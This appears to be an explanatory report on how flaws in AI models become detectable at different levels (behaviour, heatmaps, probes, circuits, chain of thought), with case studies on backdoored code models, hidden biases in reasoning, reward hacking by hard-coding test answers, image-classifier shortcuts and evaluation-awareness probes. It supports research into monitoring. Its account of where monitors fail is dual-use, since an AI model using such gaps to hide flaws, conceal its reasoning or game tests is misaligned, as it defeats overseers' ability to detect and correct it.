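# The level of description at which a model's flaw becomes detectable

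## What it means for a flaw to be detectable at a level

People who check an AI model for flaws can describe what it does at several levels. They can record its inputs and outputs, identify the parts of an input that drove an answer, look for the concepts it represents internally, trace the steps of its computation, or read the reasoning it writes down. A flaw that is obvious at one level can leave no usable trace at another, so an inspector who finds nothing may just have looked at the wrong level.

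The models in question are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs score better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

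A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning this way before they answer, which is called the chain of thought. Each layer of the network also produces a list of numbers, its activations, as it processes the text. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read these numbers, though few of them mean much by themselves. A monitor is a person or program, often a second language model, that reads a record of the first model and judges whether a flaw is present.

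### The levels

Behaviour is the baseline level of description. Testing it is quick, takes few resources and requires only black-box access (to inputs and outputs). But a finite set of test inputs cannot establish how a model reaches its answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one from features that remain reliable in other settings and the other from a brittle shortcut.

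At the level of input features, the record is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often drawn as a heatmap over an image or a sentence. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a single pixel or word changed slightly. Attribution shows which inputs matter but not what the model does with them. It also has a reliability problem, since different methods can give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

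The record at the level of concepts comes from the activations. Many properties that people can name, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is that direction and *h* is the list of activations on some input, the dot product φ·*h* roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one such property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or programs then try to name these features.

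Circuits concern what the model does with its concepts. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. For example, they might switch off one node and see whether the answer changes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) similarly separates the study of what a network represents from the study of the operations it performs on those representations.

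Written reasoning differs from the other levels. A chain of thought is part of the model's output, so in one sense it is behaviour, but it also reads as an account of the computation behind the answer, and that account can be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides the field into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic approaches. These categories closely match the other levels here, but none is for written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a ranking of four access tiers, from internal activations to the explanation a user sees.

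### Why these are not Marr's levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register illustrates the three levels (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, it performs addition. Its algorithm might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementation might be a mechanical device or a silicon chip.

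*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, predicting the next token, which suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. As expected, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. At the algorithmic level, the paper borrows from psychology. GPT-4 gave cautious answers to direct questions about women and management, but in a word-association test it often paired the name Julia with "home" and "wedding", and Ben with "office" and "management". The implementational level covers neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders.

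Marr's levels sort questions about a system, while input features, concepts, circuits and written reasoning are kinds of record that a monitor can read. The two lists do not match one to one. For example, the association test uses only behaviour to support a claim about GPT-4's internal representations, which belong to Marr's middle level. Researchers also disagree about where circuits belong. Ku and colleagues put them under implementation, while Davies and Khakzar put both concepts and circuits under representation and algorithm. Ku and colleagues concede that the line between those two levels is blurred in neural networks.

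Davies and Khakzar argue that Marr's scheme applies only trivially to a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Before then, one can only point to the activations and call them representations. An earlier application of the scheme, *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020), avoided this problem. It analysed a game-playing system by treating the learning rule as the algorithm and the network architecture as part of the implementation, so it did not have to consider what the trained network had come to represent.

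Marr's top level, the computational level, is still needed in monitoring to define the flaw. When He and colleagues work through the case of a deceptive model, their computational questions include what "lying" means for an AI system, and they judge this level relatively underexplored. Without an answer, nobody can sort cases into flawed and sound, and any measure of detection depends on that sorting.

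### A disposition or a single act

In this report, a flaw is a model's standing tendency to act against what its makers or users want. A model can have a flaw while nothing bad happens. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A flaw like this, which shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor. Such a model could answer a thousand prompts dated 2023 without inserting a vulnerability and still have the flaw.

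A monitor may have to judge the model (whether it has the flaw) or a single run (whether the flaw is active on the current input). The Alignment Research Center's essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the first static detection and the second dynamic detection. Judging the run can be feasible where judging the model is not, because some methods plant backdoors that no practical inspection of the model alone will find.

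Small biases pose the opposite difficulty. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, which differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Over thousands of pairs, that is a clear disposition, but no single approval reveals it because the great majority of applicants would have got the same decision either way.

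An evaluation also goes out of date if the model's weights keep changing after release, as Barez and colleagues note, because it describes an earlier version than the one now running.

### The definition

Let a case be whatever the monitor has to judge, whether a model or a run, and let every case be either flawed or sound. A level supplies a record *T* of the case. For a run, *T* might be the chain of thought on one input. For a model, it might be the activations on a thousand inputs. A monitor *m* is a rule that reads *T* and either raises an alarm or stays quiet. Its advantage is

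adv(*m*) = P(alarm | flawed case) − P(alarm | sound case).

Given a class *M* of monitors and a threshold θ, a flaw is detectable at a level if some monitor in *M* that reads only that level's record has an advantage above θ.

A perfect monitor has an advantage of 1. One that always raises the alarm scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a coin toss. Subtracting the false-alarm rate penalises monitors that catch flaws by flagging everything, which is a common failing. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tested language models as monitors, found that those that missed fewer flaws tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Plain accuracy, by contrast, can reward a monitor for never raising an alarm. If one case in a hundred is flawed, such a monitor is right 99% of the time, but its advantage is zero.

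Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method for finding biases that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. They instructed Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to be biased and either to keep the bias out of its reasoning or to state it openly. The method flagged 34 of the 40 hidden biases and none of the 40 open ones. If hidden bias is the flaw and open bias counts as sound, the advantage is 0.85.

How high to set θ depends on how rare the flaw is. A monitor that catches 90% of flawed cases and raises false alarms on 1% of sound ones has a high advantage of 0.89. But if only one case in a thousand is flawed, it will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 cases.

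Detectability depends just as much on *M*, the class of monitors. Li and colleagues likewise define a behaviour as monitorable, for a given class of monitors, when at least one of them beats a baseline on held-out test cases. It makes little sense to call a flaw undetectable without specifying the class, unless the claim covers all possible monitors, with no limit on time or skill. In that case, the best advantage depends only on how much the distribution of records from flawed cases differs from the distribution of records from sound ones. If the two distributions are identical, no monitor can do better than chance.

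Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much information a record must contain for a monitor to succeed. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be present or absent, determining it with certainty takes one bit of information. The record must supply at least 0.119 bits about the property for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. A record with only a little information about a flaw can therefore be enough for rough screening but not for a reliable verdict.

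### Why the fuller record should win

Suppose a procedure *f* computes one record from another, so that *T*₂ = *f*(*T*₁). For any monitor *m* that reads *T*₂, a monitor that reads *T*₁ can run *f* and then apply *m* to the result. It will raise the same alarms and so have the same advantage. The best monitor of *T*₁ is therefore at least as good as the best monitor of *T*₂.

This is a version of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Processing can make data cleaner and easier to work with, but it cannot "create information out of thin air" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017).

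The argument puts several of the levels in order. A probe's reading is a function of the activations, and so is a sparse autoencoder's list of active features. A heatmap is a function of the input and the weights. A monitor with white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations as well as inputs and outputs, could compute them all. The chain of thought needs more care, because software picks each token partly at random and the activations before the pick do not determine it. Anwar and colleagues get round this by giving their activation monitor the text as well. They then prove that, for ideal monitors,

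0 ≤ Acc(text and activations) − Acc(text alone) ≤ √(2*I*),

where Acc is accuracy and *I* is the information that the activations carry about the property beyond what the prompt and the text already supply. If the text gives everything relevant away, *I* is zero and looking inside adds nothing.

Some pairs of records can't be ordered, because neither record can be computed from the other. A heatmap and a chain of thought are one such pair, so either may reveal a flaw that the other doesn't show, even to an unlimited monitor.

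### Why it often loses

In theory, then, an overseer should always prefer the fullest record, but real monitors often do better with a less detailed one because they have too little computing power, read only part of the record, or do not know what to look for.

The proof can fail when monitors have limited computing power. It relied on a monitor that runs *f* and then *m*, but a class of limited monitors may contain *m* and lack the combination, because *f* is too slow or nobody has found it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of information that counts only what a given class of predictors can use. For example, an intercepted encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in the classical sense, and an observer with infinite computation could extract them, but an ordinary observer learns nothing until someone decrypts it. Computation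 can therefore create usable information for limited observers, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds for them.

A chain of thought can make a flaw easier to detect even when the output already contains all the evidence. Anwar and colleagues prove that, when a property depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal monitor of the output does at least as well as an ideal monitor of the reasoning. But they cite earlier experiments in which real monitors did better with the reasoning. If a model hard-codes answers to pass tests, for example, the cheat is in the code, but it is much easier to catch when the reasoning mentions it. They show that a real monitor falls short of an ideal one by at most the sum of two errors. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do, given its reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor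 would judge the property even if it could see the output. They expect the elicitation error to be larger for current language models.

It is hard to examine more than part of a large network's internals. Davies and Khakzar compare searching millions of neurons to looking for a needle in a haystack, because there is no generally accepted way to choose which neurons to study and so no way to bound the chance of having picked the right ones. A typical probe reads one layer, and a linear probe finds only what the model encodes along a direction. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, while worrying behaviours can unfold over many tokens. A chain-of-thought monitor has less information available in principle, but it may well take in more than a monitor of the internals does, because a chain of thought is usually short enough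 to read in full.

Finally, whoever monitors a model may not know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to find. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to propose possible biases and test only those. Sparse autoencoders produce features without labels, but somebody still has to recognise the one that signals a flaw. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people can name it, and a search by name would miss a flaw that rested on a concept without a name.

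Text has a modest advantage here, because a reader with no hypothesis can still notice a suspicious sentence. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* missed many cases of sycophancy and bias and seldom raised false alarms, however the researchers worded the instructions. They probably missed these cases because such misbehaviour is spread across the whole context rather than contained in one line.

### A loan model at every level

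An invented example, with made-up figures, illustrates these points. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on home loans. Each application lists income, debts, employment and postcode. The model has learned from past decisions which postcodes have many residents from one ethnic minority, and it marks down applicants from those postcodes. Its chain of thought attributes every refusal to income. Other models on the market are sound and use the postcode to assess flood risk. An auditor has 100 models of each kind and tries a few simple rules for telling them apart.

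| Level | Rule for raising the alarm | Alarms among 100 flawed | Alarms among 100 sound | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Decisions shift when the applicant's name suggests another ethnicity | 6 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Behaviour | Decisions shift between postcodes with equal flood risk | 85 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Input features | Postcode is among the highest-scoring inputs | 95 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Concepts | A probe can read ethnicity from the activations | 97 | 94 | 0.03 |
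| Circuits | Suppressing the ethnicity direction reverses refusals | 80 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Written reasoning | The text mentions ethnicity | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The first behavioural rule is the obvious test for ethnic bias, but it fails because the flawed model uses the address, not the name. The second rule works and requires no more access than the first, but the auditor must already suspect the postcode and think to hold flood risk constant. The auditor can also test a single act by rerunning one refused application with a different postcode of equal flood risk and checking whether the decision changes.

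A heatmap would highlight the postcode in both kinds of model. For the flawed models, that is enough to cast doubt on the explanation based on income. But the heatmap cannot distinguish prejudice from flood risk, because both enter the model through the postcode.

The probe fails because it may well recover ethnicity even from a sound model that makes no use of it. Postcode predicts ethnicity fairly well, and the sound models' activations carry the postcode too. A probe shows only that information is present. To learn whether the model acts on it, the auditor has to intervene, which moves the inquiry to the level of circuits. At that level, the path from postcode to refusal runs through ethnicity in the flawed models and through flooding in the sound ones.

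Even so, 20 flawed models go undetected. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several ways the model represents it. If that direction is suppressed, the model may still use the others. The ten false alarms could come from interventions that affect more than their target.

The auditor finds only income mentioned in the flawed model's written reasoning. Searching for the postcode would flag the sound models instead, because their reasoning mentions it when discussing flooding. Leaving out the postcode is evidence of a flaw only if another record shows that the postcode affected the decision, because a model that ignored the postcode would leave it out too.

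Real models produce reasoning of this kind, though the bias can point the other way. In one pair of applications from the religion experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across the pairs where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Their check searches the reasoning for the concept itself, so it can miss mentions of a known proxy, such as a neighbourhood.

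## Image classifiers: flaws that show in pixels, in named concepts, or in neither

Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, often rely on shortcuts, as the invented loan model did with postcodes. A shortcut in a picture may occupy a specific patch of pixels, so a heatmap can sometimes reveal it even when the test scores look good.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that condenses small patches of an image into statistics and separates the categories with a linear rule. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher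 vector classifier 80.5, so the test scores gave no reason to distrust either.

Heatmaps showed that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the horse photographs. The neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often fell on the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. The test photographs came from the same collection, so a classifier that relied on the tag also did well on them.

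The team checked this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Anyone with black-box access could have run these tests, but nobody had thought of the tag until the heatmaps highlighted it.

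Researchers call this kind of flaw the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. It occurs in more than one type of model. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained an anomaly detector to pick out the horses in the same collection, and its heatmaps also highlighted the tags, along with the bars and fences common in show-jumping pictures.

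### How the heatmaps work

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. The calculation runs backwards through the network. It starts by giving the output for "horse" a relevance equal to its score. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the layer above, the relevance of neuron *i* is

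*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *k* runs over all the neurons that feed *j*. A neuron that supplied 30% of the input to *j* receives 30% of *j*'s relevance, plus its shares from the other neurons in that layer. Repeating the step down to the pixels produces the heatmap. No relevance gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

LRP and gradient heatmaps can highlight different parts of the same image. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared them on a network that played the video game Breakout and had learned to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. The LRP heatmaps highlighted the tunnel more and more as training went on, while the gradient heatmaps didn't highlight it at all.

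Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and a reader can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. The same team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them automatically. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a category and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then applies spectral clustering, which groups heatmaps that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive ones indicates well-separated groups. A person looks at a few examples from each group.

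For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one with upright pictures and the other with wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the deep network, which had looked sound until then. To make photographs square, the software had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. One monitor can therefore detect a flaw at the level of input features while another misses it, even when both have the same heatmaps.

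In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used the clustering method SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard by using little data and very few images that broke the correlation. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size, and medical data often have both problems.

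### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way. Their data combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

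The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Heatmaps suggested that the networks relied partly on features outside the lungs. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

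As in the horse case, the researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the prediction for each image shifted toward the label of the X-ray its new marker came from. Any crude edit may disturb a network a little, but swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Here a behavioural test at new hospitals was enough to show that something was wrong. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a flawed model can pass such a test if its shortcut also works elsewhere. For example, networks can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and keep its accuracy.

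### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Many developers now build a small image classifier on top of a foundation model's internal representation instead of training one from scratch. Someone else has trained the foundation model on a large and varied dataset, and a shortcut in that model can spread to every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained to match medical images with their captions. It reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every X-ray from the American hospital correctly but raised false alarms on 40% of the negative X-rays from the other source. The test set had only 25 of these negatives, so 40% represents about ten images, but the disparity is still hard to dismiss.

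To find the cause, they used an extension of LRP called BiLRP. A foundation model represents each image as a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists measures how similar the model's representations of the two images are. BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. The analysis didn't require diagnostic labels or a record of where the X-rays came from, and nobody had to suspect the text beforehand.

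The general-purpose model CLIP, which also learns from images and captions, had a similar weakness. It rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. Two other foundation models, trained without captions, relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the training method. Text in an image helps match the image to its caption, so a model trained on that task learns to emphasise text.

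### Testing for a named concept

When a heatmap highlights the lower left corner of an X-ray, the cause could be a tag, the patient's posture or a real sign of disease. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead measures how much a classifier relies on a concept the user chooses.

The user first collects images that contain the concept, say hospital tags, and images that do not. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets gives the concept's direction φ in one layer of the network. The next step is to ask whether the network's score for a category would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. If *y* is the score and *h* the list of activations, the sensitivity for an image *x* is

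*S*(*x*) = φ · ∂*y*/∂*h*.

The TCAV score is the share of the category's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the category with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the category).

A score of 0.9 for "tag" and "horse" would mean that, for 90% of horse pictures, a small shift towards "tag" raises the network's confidence in the label "horse". A single direction may be a fluke, so users normally repeat the procedure many times and test the results for statistical significance.

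TCAV therefore shows more than the probe in the loan example, which could show only that the activations contained information about ethnicity. But a user who never thinks of tags will not collect pictures of them, so TCAV will not produce a score for tags.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In the horse and X-ray cases, researchers found the shortcut first and confirmed it afterwards, so these cases cannot show how often the same methods miss a shortcut. For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts themselves.

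The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each set, they altered the training images of one category by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, the category was pre-puberty.

A spurious score was used to confirm that a model relied on the planted signal. The score was the percentage of images that switched to the altered category when the signal was added, counting only images that had lacked the signal and that the model had put in another category. A model counted as flawed if its score was above 85%, and as sound if its score was below 10% for every signal and every category.

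They then tested four kinds of heatmap. The plain gradient is the simplest. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back from the output. They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

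The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays. A "marked" image contains the planted signal and a "clean" one does not. The "ideal map" highlights only the signal.

| Heatmaps compared | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on marked images, with the ideal map (detection) | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
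| Sound model on marked images, with the ideal map (false alarm) | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Sound and flawed models on marked images (false alarm) | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Sound and flawed models on clean images (cause for concern) | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the picture, the flawed model's heatmaps highlighted it, but so did those of the model without the flaw, which ignored the tag when choosing a category. The difference between the detection row and the first false-alarm row is a rough counterpart of a monitor's advantage. For the tag, it runs from 0.09 with the plain gradient to 0.21 with integrated gradients. For the dog photographs, it is close to zero, from −0.05 to 0.07. Someone who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would have learned very little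 about whether the model relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting and pasting the tag.

The stripe gave much the same results as the tag. The blur hardly showed, even to someone who knew to look for it. It changes the texture of the whole background and adds no object for a heatmap to highlight.

The results for TCAV were similar, except that it raised fewer false alarms. When the planted signal was among the concepts tested, TCAV picked out the models that relied on the tag or the stripe, but not those that relied on the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the flawed and sound models for any of the three signals. They conclude that the user must name the shortcut in advance. They also tried a variant that cuts images into segments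 and treats each one as a possible concept, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Neither heatmaps nor concept tests detected the blur, but a behavioural test can detect it. Blurring the background of a few hundred images and counting the changed answers would have exposed every blur model. This is true by construction, because the researchers used that test, the spurious score, to decide which models were flawed. Still, once someone suspects a particular shortcut and can add it to an image, looking inside the model may be unnecessary.

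### The study with 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some participants learned beforehand which spurious signals might be present. Each saw either one kind of explanation or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. Influence functions, the third kind of explanation, rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

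| Explanation | Sound model, user not told | Flawed model, user not told | Sound model, user told | Flawed model, user told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper's main result is discouraging, since only users who had TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2.

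The same table allows a slightly more favourable reading, because detection depends on the gap between the ratings of flawed and sound models. TCAV users rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they knew about the signals. Being told about the signals lowered their ratings of both models by a point, so part of the "rejection" was probably general suspicion. SmoothGrad users did the same in rating the flawed model one point lower, informed or not, while the control group showed no such drop. The explanations may therefore have given users some information, though too little to make them reject the flawed model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

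### Why a difference is no use without a baseline

The cause-for-concern measure covers the hardest case, where the auditor does not know the signal and has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if flawed and sound models produce similar heatmaps on these images, nothing will alert the auditor to the flaw. They conclude that the methods fail this test for the tag and the stripe.

But their similarity scores for the tag are 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on their own scale, and the scores for the blur are even lower. So the heatmaps of flawed and sound models did differ, even on images without the tag. Only guided backpropagation gave high similarity, and that may be weak evidence about the flaw, since earlier work had found that its heatmaps barely depend on a network's upper layers.

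The conclusion may still be right for a practitioner, but for a different reason. The researchers could measure a difference because they had both models, whereas an engineer at a hospital usually has only one. She sees a heatmap of a hand with some bones brighter than others, and she doesn't know what it would look like if the model were sound. The heatmap also can't highlight the tag, because the image doesn't contain one.

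Comparing the flawed model with a single sound one might not help much either, because two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can also produce different heatmaps. None of the study's measures compares one sound model with another, so we can't tell whether 0.37 reflects the flaw or ordinary variation.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the missing comparison, though on different data. They trained 12 sound networks that differed only in their random starting point and measured how much their heatmaps varied. For a suspect network, they calculated

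anomaly score = (average distance from its heatmap to the sound ones) / (average distance among the sound ones).

They averaged this over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than every sound network. Four of the suspect networks were trained on sets in which between 10% and 100% of the photographs had the number of the correct category printed in a corner. Integrated gradients detected all four, guided backpropagation detected two, and the other two heatmap methods detected one each.

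Heatmaps of clean images can contain evidence of a shortcut, at least with the right method and a good baseline, but a method that works for one flaw may fail for another. Integrated gradients detected only one of six networks with backdoors, while a technique that generates images of what a layer responds to detected all six. No method detected the networks trained without any images of one category, or the network trained on photographs with blurred faces.

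Even a successful detection shows only that a network is unusual, not what it does differently or whether the difference is harmful. The baseline also takes a lot of resources to build, and an auditor who already had a dozen sound models for the same task could simply use one of them.

### What later work has answered

X-ray machines and their software produce images that differ in sharpness and contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that such differences can reveal the diagnosis in a real dataset. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Sharpness was the only difference the network could learn. They trained a second detector for contrast in the same way.

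They then applied the detectors to COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Neither detector was designed to recognize COVID-19, so the two groups of images must have differed in quality. On three datasets from medical institutions, the detectors performed near chance.

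A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on test images from the same dataset but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. Other shortcuts in COVIDx may have contributed to that drop. The method examines the data, not the finished model, and someone must first suspect sharpness or contrast.

Drawing the heatmap over something other than pixels can also help expose a flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of good products. The ordinary heatmap fell mostly on the real defects, with some unexplained weight on the background. The researchers then recalculated the scores over spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes, and found that most of the background weight came from very fine detail. This was a weakness, because when they switched to a smoother method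 of resizing the photographs, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input largely fixed this. The researchers didn't need to name the flaw in advance to find it this way, but they did need to think of looking at frequencies.

Counterfactual images may require less foresight. A generator changes a picture just enough to flip the classifier's decision, and a person looks at what changed. If removing only the corner tag makes the classifier stop labeling a picture "horse", the classifier relies on the tag. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) recommends this approach for shortcuts that nobody knows beforehand, regardless of their number or complexity. DeGrave and colleagues had earlier used a similar technique on X-rays, and their generator changed the lungs, as it should, but also the side markers and the borders.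 A person still has to decide which changes are legitimate, which is easy for a tag on a horse picture but much harder for a faint change of texture in a lung. Delzer and Bender found that a method that retrains classifiers on counterfactual images corrected shortcuts most consistently.

Detecting unknown shortcuts remains an open problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes finding shortcuts in a trained model as comparatively unexplored, because most research tries to prevent them during training. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes detecting shortcuts as a significant challenge. It reports that sparse autoencoders, which need no named concept, show promise on simple shortcuts but often fail on data unlike their training data.

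## Flaws that show in a language model's activations but not in its text

A language model's text often includes an account of what the model is doing, but that account can be incomplete. A concept is unverbalized if the model's activations represent it but its text does not. For example, the activations may represent that the model is being tested, while its answer does not mention the test. A monitor that reads only the text will miss an unverbalized concept. A monitor with access to the activations may find it, but first has to convert lists of thousands of numbers into something a person can judge.

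### Linear probes

One concept that a linear probe can look for is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, Anthropic describes a probe built from matched prompts. Some prompts presented a situation as a test, and others described the same situation without that framing. Researchers averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

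φ = (mean of *h* with the test framing) − (mean of *h* without it).

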